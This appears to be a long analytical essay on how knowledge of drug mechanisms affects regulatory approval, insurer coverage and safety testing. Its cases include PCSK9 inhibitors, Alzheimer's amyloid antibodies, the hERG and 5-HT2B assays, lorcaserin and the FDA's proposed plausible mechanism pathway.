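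Repatha's sales were $141 million in 2016, $319 million in 2017, the year of FOURIER, and $550 million in 2018. They rose to $661 million in 2019 even though treatment now cost much less per patient, so many more people must have been taking the drug. By 2024 sales had reached $2.2 billion. The outcome data and the price cuts came too close together for us to separate their effects using annual sales. But sales were still modest a year after FOURIER, which suggests that proof of benefit had not been enough at the old price.

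### PCSK9 drugs in 2026

Repatha is now one of Amgen's main products. Its sales rose 37% to just under $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to trend's *Amgen wird dank Kassenschlager erneut etwas optimistischer* (2026). In late 2025 Amgen reported another outcome trial, in about 12,000 people at high risk who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Over a median of four and a half years, Repatha cut the risk of a first serious event by 25%. Amgen (2026) announced in July that the European Medicines Agency's expert committee had backed the drug's use in such patients.

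The same month, the FDA (2026) approved Merck's enlicitide (Lipfendra), the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form. It based the decision on two trials with 3,207 adults who were already taking as much statin as they could tolerate. The main measure was again the change in LDL, assessed after 24 weeks. Merck (2026) reported reductions of 56% and 59% compared with placebo. The FDA still accepted LDL as a surrogate, and it had even better reason to than in 2015, because trials had since tied PCSK9 inhibition itself to fewer heart attacks.

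Merck set a much lower price for its pill, enlicitide, than the antibody makers charged for their injections in 2015. Its list price is $315 for 30 days, or about $3,800 a year, and Merck is still running trials to see whether it prevents heart attacks and strokes (Cameron, 2026, *FDA approves cholesterol pill more powerful than statins*). Until it is approved for that use, its role is limited to supplementing statins, according to Hovnanians (2026) in *The Benefits and Limits of Enlicitide, With Ninel Hovnanians, MD*. ABC News' *FDA approves a first-of-its-kind pill to cut cholesterol in high-risk patients* (2026) attributes poor access to the injections over the past decade to high prices, insurers' restrictions and doctors' reluctance to prescribe them.

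### The amyloid hypothesis

In people with Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid-beta forms clumps, or plaques, between brain cells. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, this build-up starts the disease. A second protein, tau, then forms tangles inside nerve cells, the cells die, and the patient loses memory and other abilities. If the hypothesis is right, a drug that removes amyloid early enough should slow the decline.

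There is good genetic evidence that amyloid-beta contributes to Alzheimer's. Inherited faults in the gene for its precursor protein, or in the genes for the enzyme that cuts amyloid-beta out of that protein, can cause the disease in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the precursor gene and often develop Alzheimer's early. In 2012 researchers at deCODE in Iceland described a rare variant of the same gene that reduces amyloid production and protects against dementia in old age. As with PCSK9, geneticists had found both harmful and protective variants.

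Other evidence was less encouraging. Many older people have plaques but no dementia, and the amount of plaque is a poor guide to how ill a patient is. Several drugs that reduced amyloid production failed to help patients, and some slightly worsened their thinking. Supporters of the hypothesis replied that the trials had started too late in the disease or that the drugs had removed too little plaque. Amyloid may well start the disease but matter little once it is under way. Genetic evidence cannot rule this out, because inherited variants act for decades before the first symptom. Amyloid also had no equivalent of the statin trials, since nobody had shown that clearing it from a patient's brain slowed the disease.

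### Two trials and one approval

Aducanumab is an antibody that attaches to clumped amyloid so that the brain's immune cells remove it. Biogen and its partner Eisai tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 people in the early stages of Alzheimer's. In March 2019 they stopped both trials because an interim analysis suggested the drug was unlikely to work. BioSpace's *6 Drugs Approved Despite Failed Trials or Minimal Data* recounts that they reversed course within months, after analysing a larger dataset.

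The main measure was an 18-point scale that rates memory, judgement and the ability to manage daily life. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points. In ENGAGE, the high-dose group declined 2% more than the placebo group. Biogen argued that fewer patients in ENGAGE had received the full high dose for long enough, because the company had changed the dosing rules partway through. The explanation was plausible, but Biogen had found it after seeing the results, and the FDA's statistical reviewer was not persuaded.

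Aducanumab removed plaque in both trials, by about 71% in EMERGE and 59% in ENGAGE. ENGAGE therefore raised doubts about the amyloid hypothesis as well as the drug, since patients lost more than half their plaque without any sign of benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted almost unanimously that the evidence did not show that aducanumab slowed decline. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, under the brand name Aduhelm. It used accelerated approval, which requires only a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The surrogate for aducanumab was the reduction in plaque. The FDA had not asked its advisers whether they accepted that surrogate, and three of them resigned after the approval.

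### Medicare's decision

Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Most Americans with Alzheimer's have Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, so Medicare would have paid most of the bill. If half a million people had taken the drug, it would have cost $28 billion a year. In 2019 Medicare spent about $37 billion on all the drugs that doctors and clinics give to outpatients. This possible expense contributed to a large rise in Medicare premiums for 2022, before the programme had decided whether to cover Aduhelm.

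Some hospitals refused to give Aduhelm, and several private insurers called it experimental. Biogen halved the price to $28,200 at the start of 2022, but the drug still failed commercially. In April 2022 Medicare issued a rule for all antibodies that target amyloid. Medicare would pay for drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of a surrogate only for patients in randomised trials. It would pay much more widely for drugs with full approval based on evidence that patients had benefited, as long as doctors entered their patients in a study or registry.

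Biogen won approval for Aduhelm on the basis of its mechanism, but hardly anyone paid for the drug, which brought in about $3 million in 2021. The company dismantled most of the drug's sales operation in May 2022, and in January 2024 it announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

### Lecanemab: a similar mechanism with a positive trial

Eisai and Biogen tested a second amyloid-clearing antibody, lecanemab (Leqembi), in Clarity AD, an 18-month trial with 1,795 people who had early Alzheimer's. On the same 18-point scale, patients declined by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo. This 27% reduction was statistically significant, but doctors disagree about whether a patient or family would notice a difference as small as 0.45 points. About one in eight patients on lecanemab had brain swelling, usually without symptoms, though a few cases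 of swelling or bleeding have been fatal.

Medicare followed its own rule closely in 2023. Although the results of Clarity AD were already public when the FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January, Medicare covered the drug only in trials, and it sold very little. On 6 July the FDA gave it full approval, and Medicare began covering it the same day for patients whose doctors joined a registry. The list price was $26,500 a year, only slightly less than Aduhelm's after its price cut.

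Leqembi sales grew slowly at first, to about $10 million in 2023, partly because clinics had to arrange fortnightly infusions and repeated brain scans. Biogen (2026) reported worldwide sales of $184 million for the second quarter of 2026. Third-quarter sales were $202 million, up 67% on a year earlier, including $107 million from the United States, according to 康 (2026), in *百健第三季財報超預期 新藥挹注銷售全年EPS預期收窄*. BioArctic's *Sales of Leqembi® totaled 32.2 billion yen in the third quarter 2026* (2026) reports that quarter's sales in yen, the currency of Eisai's accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Biogen CEO Sees Edge Over Lilly With At-Home Alzheimer’s Drug* (2026) reported that new patients were splitting about evenly at the start of the year between Leqembi and Eli Lilly's Kisunla, another amyloid antibody.

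Eisai and Biogen now argue that lecanemab's benefit grows with time. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) describes a gap of 2.05 points after five years between patients on the drug and untreated people in a separate study. Either a mechanism that slows the disease itself or differences between the two groups could produce a widening gap. The placebo comparison ended at 18 months, and patients who stay on a drug for five years are probably doing better than those who leave.

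### Price, outcomes and England's rules

Payers may be paying for outcomes and not mechanisms, or they may object to high prices and cite missing evidence as their reason to refuse. Decisions in England help to distinguish these explanations because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes its rules and reasoning.

At the time of these decisions, NICE normally accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in good health. Its manual allows companies to use a surrogate endpoint and ranks the evidence that can support one. The strongest evidence is randomised trials showing that drugs which change the surrogate also change patients' outcomes. Observational studies linking the surrogate to those outcomes rank second, and biological plausibility, which includes an account of the mechanism, ranks last.

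In 2016, before FOURIER had reported, NICE recommended both PCSK9 antibodies for people at high risk. It had rejected evolocumab in an earlier draft but accepted it after Amgen offered a confidential discount. It estimated how many heart attacks the drugs would prevent largely from the relationship between LDL and heart attacks in the statin trials. NICE did much the same in 2021 for inclisiran, a twice-yearly injection that stops the liver from making PCSK9, although no outcome trial of that drug had finished. But in its final draft guidance in June 2025, NICE rejected lecanemab despite evidence that it slowed decline. It judged the benefit too small to justify the cost of the drug and of the infusions and scans that go with it.

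| Payer and drug | Evidence when the payer decided | Price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US insurers, PCSK9 antibodies, 2015–16 | Lower LDL | About $14,000 a year before rebates | Refused about half of patients |
| NICE, PCSK9 antibodies, 2016 | Lower LDL | Confidential discount | Accepted for people at high risk |
| NICE, inclisiran, 2021 | Lower LDL | Confidential discount | Accepted for people with heart disease and high LDL |
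| Medicare, aducanumab, 2022 | Less plaque, conflicting trials | $28,200 a year | Covered only in trials |
| Medicare, lecanemab, July 2023 | Less plaque, 27% slower decline | $26,500 a year | Covered with a registry |
| NICE, lecanemab, 2025 | Less plaque, 27% slower decline | Confidential discount | Rejected in final draft guidance |

Medicare treated the two Alzheimer's drugs very differently because only one had a convincing trial. Price cannot explain the difference, since the drugs cost nearly the same and worked in much the same way. Medicare also does not officially consider cost when it decides on coverage, although it is hard to believe that officials ignored a possible $28 billion bill when they wrote the rule.

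NICE paid for drugs that had no outcome trial and refused one that had a positive trial, because it expected more benefit for its money from the drugs it paid for. Outcome data therefore cannot explain the English decisions. Price also seems to be the main reason American insurers resisted the PCSK9 antibodies, given how little changed in the year after FOURIER.

Payers therefore seem to buy the benefit they expect, at a price they think it justifies. Knowing a drug's mechanism can raise that expectation, as it did for PCSK9 inhibitors. But NICE trusted LDL as a predictor of benefit because earlier companies and governments had paid for statin trials with tens of thousands of patients, and those trials would have been just as persuasive if nobody had known what an LDL receptor was. Knowledge of PCSK9 gave companies reason to think that an antibody against the protein would lower LDL, which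 they could then show in a 24-week trial. This was valuable to them because they could start selling their drugs before their outcome trials had finished, though in the United States they sold few at the price they wanted.

### Who paid for the science

None of these payers had commissioned the research that revealed the targets. Public research agencies in France and Canada supported much of the original work on PCSK9. A charitable foundation paid for the Dallas study in which Cohen and Hobbs first found people with disabled copies of the gene, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the study that linked those variants to heart disease. Amgen paid for FOURIER, as Sabatine and colleagues disclose, but that trial tested whether the drug worked after the earlier research had explained why it should.

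This division of labour is common. Cleary and colleagues (2018), in *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*, examined the 210 new drugs that the FDA approved in those years. They searched a public database for papers about each drug and about the drugs' 151 known targets, and matched the more than 2 million papers they found to NIH grants. More than $100 billion of NIH funding had contributed to research connected with the drugs, and every drug had some. More than 90% of that money was for research on the targets, not the drugs themselves.

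For drugs from target-based discovery, 95% of the years of grant funding came up only in the searches for targets, compared with 82% for drugs from phenotypic screening. In the target-based group, research on the target generally came before research on the drug, as one would expect if companies were building on the earlier work.

These figures measure public research on a drug's target, including work the developer may not have needed. A paper counts if it concerns the target, even if it was published after the drug was designed or dealt with an unrelated disease. Some targets are involved in so many processes that thousands of laboratories study them for other reasons. The $100 billion is therefore a poor estimate of what it cost to discover 210 mechanisms, though it is good evidence that companies rarely start from nothing.

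A later paper, *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, found NIH-funded research behind 354 of the 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, and behind all 217 of their known targets. In a set of 387 drugs, *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* counted about eight times as many papers on the targets as on the drugs. The public seldom owns any of the result. According to *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs*, only 34 of the drugs, about 11% of those with patent listings, had a patent that came from NIH-funded work.

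Companies have trouble owning a mechanism too. Amgen held patents that claimed every antibody that attaches to a particular part of PCSK9 and keeps it away from the LDL receptor, and it sued Sanofi and Regeneron for selling one. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Amgen, because the company had described 26 such antibodies and claimed far more without explaining how to make them. Amgen could keep other companies from copying Repatha, but not from using the knowledge that blocking PCSK9 lowers LDL, as Sanofi and Regeneron did in 2015 and Merck did again for its pill.

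## Terfenadine and fenfluramine: mechanism knowledge in drug safety

Researchers can study how a drug causes harm as well as how it helps. If they find the protein responsible for the harm, companies can test new compounds against it in a laboratory before any patient takes them. Two drugs used by millions of Americans led to routine tests of this kind: terfenadine, an allergy drug that disturbed some patients' heart rhythm, and fenfluramine, a diet drug that damaged heart valves.

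### Terfenadine and the blocked enzyme

In 1985 the FDA approved terfenadine, sold as Seldane, the first antihistamine in the United States that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo in trials. The FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* summarises the case of a 39-year-old woman treated at a naval hospital in Maryland in 1989 after she had been fainting for two days. She was taking an ordinary dose of terfenadine and had treated herself for a yeast infection with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug. She had torsades de pointes, a rapid heart rhythm that can be fatal. Her QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to fire and reset with each beat, was 655 milliseconds after adjustment for heart rate, compared with under 460 in most healthy women.

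According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, this was the first recognised case with terfenadine, and it alerted doctors to the danger from drugs not used to treat the heart.

Terfenadine itself does very little to relieve allergies. A liver enzyme called CYP3A4 converts nearly all of each dose into fexofenadine, which relieves the symptoms. Ketoconazole and common antibiotics such as erythromycin block the enzyme, and serious liver disease can weaken it. Unconverted terfenadine then builds up in the blood and blocks channels through which potassium leaves heart muscle cells. The cells need that outflow to reset after each beat, so blocking it lengthens the QT interval.

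Two studies published together in March 1993 established most of this, as the industry newsletter Pink Sheet reported at the time. In one, Peter Honig's group gave six healthy volunteers terfenadine and then added ketoconazole. Unconverted terfenadine appeared in the blood of all six, their QT intervals lengthened, and four could not finish the course of ketoconazole. In the other, Raymond Woosley's group at Georgetown University tested terfenadine and fexofenadine on heart cells from cats. Terfenadine blocked the potassium current, but fexofenadine did not, even at 30 times the concentration at which terfenadine had half its maximum effect.

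Roy and colleagues then identified the human channel in 1996 as hERG, named after the gene that encodes it (the human ether-à-go-go-related gene). Fexofenadine did not block it. Geneticists already knew that inherited faults in this gene could cause the same disturbance of heart rhythm.

### Why the FDA changed its mind about Seldane

Knowing about the enzyme allowed the FDA to list the drugs that patients should not combine with terfenadine. The agency required a boxed warning in 1992, after the death of a 29-year-old woman who had started ketoconazole for a nail fungus. The manufacturer also wrote to doctors three times.

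The warnings greatly reduced the dangerous combinations but did not end them. The FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997) explains why. People kept leftover tablets for the next allergy season, when they might be taking an antibiotic from a different doctor. Pharmacists' software missed some combinations, and the list of interacting drugs kept growing.

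The FDA urged the manufacturer to develop fexofenadine as a separate drug, and approved it in July 1996 as Allegra. Until then, the agency had considered terfenadine's risks acceptable even though other non-drowsy antihistamines were available, because some patients might respond better to terfenadine for reasons nobody could identify. That reason no longer applied once Allegra was available, because terfenadine patients had been getting their relief from fexofenadine all along and would lose nothing by switching. In January 1997 the FDA proposed to withdraw approval of terfenadine. The agency could not have made this case from side-effect reports alone, because it had to know that fexofenadine provided the relief and terfenadine caused the harm.

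The manufacturer, by then called Hoechst Marion Roussel, had no plans to stop selling Seldane when it launched Allegra, according to Pink Sheet's *HMR Seldane marketing future under discussion at FDA*. But a generic version of terfenadine was close to approval, and withdrawing Seldane on safety grounds would keep the generic off the market too. FDA (1998) announced that the company had stopped distributing Seldane on 1 February 1998, soon after the agency approved a version of Allegra with a decongestant.

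Allegra became the best-selling drug of Hoechst's successor, Aventis, with sales of $2.2 billion in 2002, according to Pharmafile's *Aventis cautious as growth slows*. Its safety record has remained good. The review *Fexofenadine* describes studies in which healthy adults took up to 690 milligrams twice a day with no more effect on the heart than a placebo. It also mentions one 1999 report of torsades de pointes in a patient who had other risk factors.

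### The hERG test

Between 1997 and 2001, companies also withdrew cisapride (for heartburn), astemizole (for allergies) and grepafloxacin (an antibiotic) because of torsades de pointes. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* describes how later work traced the problem in all of them to hERG. Regulators could now ask about a single protein, whereas after thalidomide they could only ask for tests in more kinds of animal.

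In 2005, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common testing rules, completed two guidelines. S7B covers laboratory and animal studies, including a hERG assay, and E14 covers studies in people.

A hERG assay measures how strongly a compound blocks the channel. Researchers engineer cells, often from a human kidney cell line, to make hERG. *Nonclinical cardiovascular safety of pitolisant*, on a drug for narcolepsy, describes a typical procedure. The researchers sealed an electrode to a single cell and changed its voltage in a fixed pattern to open the channels. They measured the current, then exposed the cell to increasing concentrations of the drug, waiting about ten minutes each time for the current to settle. They also tested a known hERG blocker to check that the assay was working.

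The main result is the IC50, the drug concentration that halves the current. The safety margin is the IC50 divided by the highest concentration of free drug (drug not attached to blood proteins) expected in patients. IC50s for the same drug can vary a lot between laboratories. For terfenadine, *New Insights into Ion Channels* gives published values from 31 to 300 nanomoles per litre. If a patient's blood held 10 nanomoles per litre of free terfenadine, the margin would be about 3 using the lowest IC50 and 30 using the highest. Companies have often treated a margin of 30 as reasonably safe, so whether they keep or drop a compound could depend on which laboratory tested it.

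E14 introduced the "thorough QT" study, in which healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo and an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. The antibiotic shows whether the study can detect a small change. The company tries to rule out that the new drug lengthens the interval by an average of 10 milliseconds. A change of that size would not endanger a healthy volunteer, but the effect could be larger in a sick patient with more of the drug in their blood.

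According to *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025), no company has had to withdraw a drug from the US market because of torsades de pointes since these rules took effect. Better chemistry and closer monitoring in trials probably also contributed to the drop from four withdrawals in about five years to none in two decades.

### Safe drugs that fail the test

A compound can block hERG without being dangerous. Verapamil, a long-established heart drug, blocks it strongly but rarely causes torsades de pointes. According to *Integrating drug effects on individual cardiac ionic currents and cardiac action potentials*, this is because verapamil also blocks a calcium current that delays the heart cell's reset, and the two effects largely cancel out. Ranolazine, a chest pain drug, also blocks hERG but offsets the effect by reducing a sodium current.

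*QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* cites a comparison of laboratory and animal tests with human QT studies for 150 drugs that found a high rate of such false positives. A company that discovered verapamil today might well drop it because of one. Nobody knows how many good drugs companies have abandoned this way, because a compound that fails in the laboratory usually never reaches a published trial.

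In 2013 regulators, companies and academics began work on a more complete test, the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA). Researchers measure a drug's effects on several heart currents, combine them in a computer model of a human heart cell, and check the prediction in heart cells grown from human stem cells. ICH added these methods to its guidance in 2022 as optional follow-up studies. Derakhchan, Rockley and colleagues (2026), in *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, found no published case in which a drug's approval had depended on CiPA data. A company whose compound passes the hERG test has little reason to pay for the fuller explanation, so CiPA is mainly useful to companies that want to keep developing a promising compound that failed the hERG test.

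The 2022 revision also let companies save money with the basic test. They can now often use electrocardiograms from early trials instead of running a separate thorough QT study. If those trials didn't reach high enough doses, a good hERG margin and an animal study showing no QT prolongation can help make up for the missing data. Ji and colleagues at the FDA found that thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the QT reports the agency reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023. Most of the fall came from an earlier decision to accept data from early trials, but reviewers used the combined laboratory and animal evidence in 51 reviews between 2020 and 2024.

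The 2022 rules were still in force in 2026. The only final guideline ICH adopted at its June meeting concerned the conduct of clinical trials, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Companies and regulators are discussing changes to S7A, the broader 2000 guideline on drug safety studies. *Revisiting ICH S7A after 25 years*, by Valentin and colleagues, reports on a February 2026 workshop on the subject.

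The standard hERG assay can miss some dangerous drugs because it measures only how a compound affects channels already on the cell's surface. The leukaemia drug arsenic trioxide and the antimicrobial drug pentamidine keep new channels from reaching the surface. This effect takes hours, so a ten-minute exposure may not reveal it.

### Fenfluramine and 5-HT2B

Fenfluramine reduces appetite by increasing the effects of serotonin, a chemical messenger. In the 1990s many American doctors prescribed it with the stimulant phentermine, a combination known as fen-phen. In 1997 Heidi Connolly of the Mayo Clinic and her colleagues described 24 women with no history of heart trouble who developed heart valve disease after taking the combination. *5-HT2C Receptor Stimulation in Obesity Treatment* reports that scans about a year after they started treatment showed misshapen, leaking valves in all 24. About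 a third also had newly discovered high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

The 24 cases could not show how common the damage was, because doctors had selected these women because they were ill. But other reports soon followed, and in September 1997 the makers withdrew fenfluramine and its close relative dexfenfluramine at the FDA's request. Within a year, three studies with comparison groups had supported the link, according to *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*. The FDA had acted before anyone had a good explanation for the link.

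The damaged valves looked like those of patients with carcinoid tumours, which release large amounts of serotonin. Serotonin acts on more than a dozen kinds of receptor, so to find the one responsible, researchers compared drugs known to damage valves with similar drugs that seemed harmless. In 2000 they reported that the harmful drugs activated a receptor called 5-HT2B, which is present on heart valves and can make valve cells multiply. Fenfluramine did this mainly through a breakdown product, norfenfluramine.

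The same receptor helped explain valve damage from other drugs, including the migraine treatments ergotamine and methysergide and the Parkinson's drugs pergolide and cabergoline. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* notes that a drug that blocks 5-HT2B prevented pergolide from damaging valves in rats. The paper, which reports a randomised trial of another drug, benfluorex, adds that activating the receptor seems to be necessary but does not explain why only some patients become seriously ill. Companies can avoid drugs that activate the receptor even though researchers have not worked out the full chain of events that leads to valve damage.

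Benfluorex, a diabetes drug sold by the French company Servier, stayed on the market until 2009, although the body converts it into norfenfluramine too. That was twelve years after fenfluramine's withdrawal and nine years after researchers published evidence implicating 5-HT2B. Regulators acted after French doctors reported cases and the randomised trial linked the drug to valve damage. No rule had required companies to test old drugs against the newly suspected receptor.

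### A test without a rule

Companies now commonly check new compounds for activity at 5-HT2B, even though regulators do not generally require it. *The Missing Enzymes* states that the hERG assay is the only test of this kind that both the FDA and the EMA require, apart from tests of abuse potential for drugs that act on the brain. In 2012, AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer proposed a panel of 44 proteins, including 5-HT2B, that any company could use to look for off-target effects.

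Contract laboratories sell such panels as a standard service. *Structure-Based Design and Optimization of FPPQ* describes a possible antipsychotic that its developers sent to one of them, Eurofins, for 74 binding tests and 13 enzyme tests. They also ordered a separate test of whether the compound activated 5-HT2B. The separate test is needed because some compounds bind to the receptor without activating it. In *Binding and functional structure-activity similarities of 4-substituted 2,5-dimethoxyphenyl isopropylamine analogues*, two compounds bound tightly but did not activate it at all. A company that relied on binding alone might reject a harmless drug, which can also happen with the hERG test.

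### Lorcaserin

Arena Pharmaceuticals designed lorcaserin to keep fenfluramine's benefit without its known harm. The drug was meant to activate 5-HT2C, another serotonin receptor, which helps control appetite, while largely sparing 5-HT2B. *Role of serotonin in body weight, insulin secretion and glycaemic control* reports that lorcaserin has 104-fold selectivity for 5-HT2C over 5-HT2B and that patients with obesity lost about 5% of their weight on it.

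The FDA approved lorcaserin in 2012, although rats given very high doses had developed tumours. *A Systematic Review of the European Rapid Alert System* reports that the company withdrew its European application in 2013 because the EMA's experts thought the risks, including depression and valve disease, outweighed the benefits.

The FDA also required a large trial after approval, in which about 12,000 people with heart disease or a high risk of it took lorcaserin or a placebo for several years. The trial did not show a clear increase in valve disease, but the FDA's later analysis found cancer in 462 patients on lorcaserin (7.7%) and 423 on placebo (7.1%). If the drug caused the whole difference, it gave cancer to about one in 170 people who took it. The company withdrew lorcaserin in February 2020 at the FDA's request.

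*Obesity, diabetes, and cancer* notes that the difference was not statistically significant, though it appeared only after six months and grew with longer use, as one might expect if the drug was the cause. Nobody had a convincing mechanism for the cancers. The FDA decided that modest weight loss did not justify the possible risk.

A test for 5-HT2B could not have detected a cancer risk, just as a monitor built to catch one known failure of an AI model may miss a different one. The trial revealed the signal because its staff recorded all kinds of serious illness in thousands of people for years, including illnesses nobody expected the drug to cause.

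### Fenfluramine's return

Belgian doctors had kept using fenfluramine for a few children with Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in infancy and often resists other drugs. Trials later showed that it greatly reduced seizures, and the FDA approved it for Dravet syndrome in June 2020 as Fintepla. In 2022 the agency extended the approval to Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, another severe childhood epilepsy. UCB, which also sells Keppra and Briviact, had just bought Fintepla's developer, Zogenix.

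The children take lower doses than dieters did, but norfenfluramine still activates 5-HT2B. The FDA therefore required an ultrasound scan of the heart before treatment, every six months during it, and once three to six months after it ends. The French regulator was still restricting access to the drug in February 2026 (ANSM 2021, page since updated). Fintepla's US label lists its mechanism for reducing seizures as unknown, so researchers can explain the drug's best-known harm better than its benefit.

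Other companies are trying to separate the two. In 2024 the Danish company Lundbeck agreed to pay about $2.6 billion for Longboard Pharmaceuticals, whose main drug, bexicaserin, was in trials for severe epilepsies. Like lorcaserin, it activates 5-HT2C and largely avoids 5-HT2B.

### Would companies have paid anyway?

Terfenadine and fenfluramine both harmed patients. In each case, researchers then identified the protein responsible, and laboratories developed a cheap assay for it that became routine. Regulators made the hERG assay compulsory, while companies adopted the 5-HT2B assay voluntarily.

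| Step | Terfenadine and hERG | Fenfluramine and 5-HT2B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors recognise the harm | 1989 | 1997 |
| Researchers identify the protein | 1996 | 2000 |
| US sales end | 1998 | 1997 |
| Testing becomes standard | International guideline, 2005 | Voluntary industry panel, 2012 |

An earlier case suggests that companies would have been slow to act without pressure. Thioridazine, an antipsychotic, went on sale in the United States in 1959. *Two Sudden and Unexpected Deaths of Patients with Schizophrenia* recounts that in 1964 doctors reported abnormal electrocardiograms in 28 patients and two deaths at high doses. The manufacturer consulted the psychiatrist Thomas Ban, who compared thioridazine with two similar drugs. Electrocardiograms were abnormal in all six patients on thioridazine, three of six on the second drug and one of six on the third. Ban could not persuade the company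 that this mattered, and it did not add a warning. Electrocardiograms were cheap and widely available in the 1960s, although nobody could have run a hERG assay then.

With terfenadine, a company that didn't sell the drug paid for part of the explanation. Woosley's study of heart cells had funding from Sepracor, a small company seeking a patent on the use of fexofenadine for allergies. Proof that fexofenadine didn't harm the heart would make that patent valuable. Seldane's owner at the time, Marion Merrell Dow, already held a patent on the fexofenadine molecule, but called its development a "top priority" only after the deaths and warnings. Hoechst later licensed Sepracor's US rights. BioCentury's *Implications of FDA's Seldane decision* (1997) reported that Sepracor expected the planned withdrawal to strengthen its position in negotiations over rights in the rest of the world.

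Companies' use of the 5-HT2B test shows that they will pay for safety knowledge that no specific rule requires when getting it is cheap and going without it is expensive. Fenfluramine's US seller, later called Wyeth, set aside about $21 billion for patients' claims. A laboratory test costs almost nothing compared with that, or with dropping a drug after years of trials. But companies adopted the test only after patients had been injured and other researchers had identified the receptor, so we can infer little from this about whether they would have paid to discover an unknown hazard.

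Buyers put little pressure on them. The Spokesman-Review reported that Americans received 6.5 million prescriptions for Seldane products between January and November 1996. By then the boxed warning had been in place for four years, and loratadine, another non-drowsy antihistamine, had been available for three.

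## The FDA's plausible mechanism pathway: approval where trials cannot be run

Companies could test the drugs described so far on many patients, so regulators and insurers could judge them by results even when nobody knew how they worked. But some genetic diseases are so rare that a drug may suit only one person. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a way to approve such drugs with very little trial evidence, provided the developer could show that the drug corrects the known cause of the disease. Under this proposal, whether a company may sell a drug could depend on understanding its mechanism.

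### A drug made for one infant

KJ Muldoon became seriously ill within two days of his birth in Pennsylvania in August 2024. His liver could not make a working version of CPS1 (carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1), an enzyme that helps turn ammonia into urea. The body produces ammonia whenever it breaks down protein, and without CPS1 the ammonia builds up in the blood and can damage the brain. The disease affects about one in 1.3 million babies, and roughly half of those with the severe early form die in infancy. Doctors can limit the child's protein, give drugs that remove nitrogen by another route, and eventually transplant a liver.

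KJ had inherited a faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent. In one copy, a single wrong DNA letter created a stop signal partway through the gene, so his cells made a shortened, useless enzyme. In about six months, a team in Philadelphia led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru designed a drug to correct that letter.

The drug consists of tiny fatty particles that carry two kinds of RNA into liver cells. One contains instructions for making an adenine base editor, a protein that changes the DNA letter A into one that the cell reads as G. The other is a guide RNA that matches the DNA around KJ's mutation and brings the editor there. Changing the A to G at that spot restores the normal sequence. One corrected copy of the gene should be enough for a cell, since KJ's parents each have only one working copy and are healthy.

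The team tested the treatment in mice with KJ's mutation and checked its safety in monkeys. According to Becaris Publishing, the FDA took less than a week to authorise it for KJ under "expanded access", which lets doctors give an unapproved drug to a seriously ill patient. He received three doses, starting in February 2025. In the seven weeks after the first dose, he could eat more protein and his doctors halved his nitrogen-removing medicine. He also got through viral infections, which can cause dangerous rises in ammonia in children with the disease.

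A liver biopsy would have been too risky, so KJ's doctors inferred from the animal tests and his improvement that the edit had worked.

The researchers could not have run a randomised trial of this drug, because they had no group of patients with the same mutation. A trial in other babies with CPS1 deficiency would have needed a different guide RNA for almost every family. It would also have left the babies in the control group at risk of brain damage during the trial.

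### What Prasad and Makary proposed

*FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (Prasad and Makary, 2025) uses KJ's treatment as its model. At the time, Vinay Prasad ran the FDA centre that reviews gene therapies, and Marty Makary was the agency's commissioner. They set five conditions for the pathway.

To use the pathway, a developer must start with a disease whose cause is known. The pathway excludes diseases defined by "dozens of unclear genomewide associations", as quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Announces New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025). That rules out much of the genetic evidence that companies use to choose targets for common diseases.

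The treatment must then act on the cause, or very close to it. Corticosteroids would not qualify, because doctors use them to calm inflammation in many different diseases. KJ's drug met this condition because it acted directly on the cause of his disease.

Doctors must also know how the disease usually progresses without the treatment. This "natural history" replaces a control group, since it is the only way to judge how the patient would have fared untreated. In KJ's case, doctors knew that a lack of CPS1 leads to high ammonia.

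Next, the developer must show that the drug reached its target and changed it. King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway” for Development and Approval* (2025) explains that the evidence could come from a biopsy, or from an animal model when a biopsy would be unsafe. Prasad and Makary accepted that animal models can mislead. In some cases, they would require this evidence only for the first patient.

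Finally, the patients must get better, so a developer could meet the first four conditions and still not win approval. The FDA would look for consistent improvement in diseases that steadily worsen, and for long periods of remission in diseases whose symptoms come and go.

The FDA would consider approval after a developer had successfully treated several patients in a row, each with a drug made for that person, so one recovery like KJ's would not be enough. The developer could then use the combined data to support similar drugs for other mutations or diseases. Prasad and Makary gave the example of a disease with 150 mutations that all have the same effect but may each need a different therapy.

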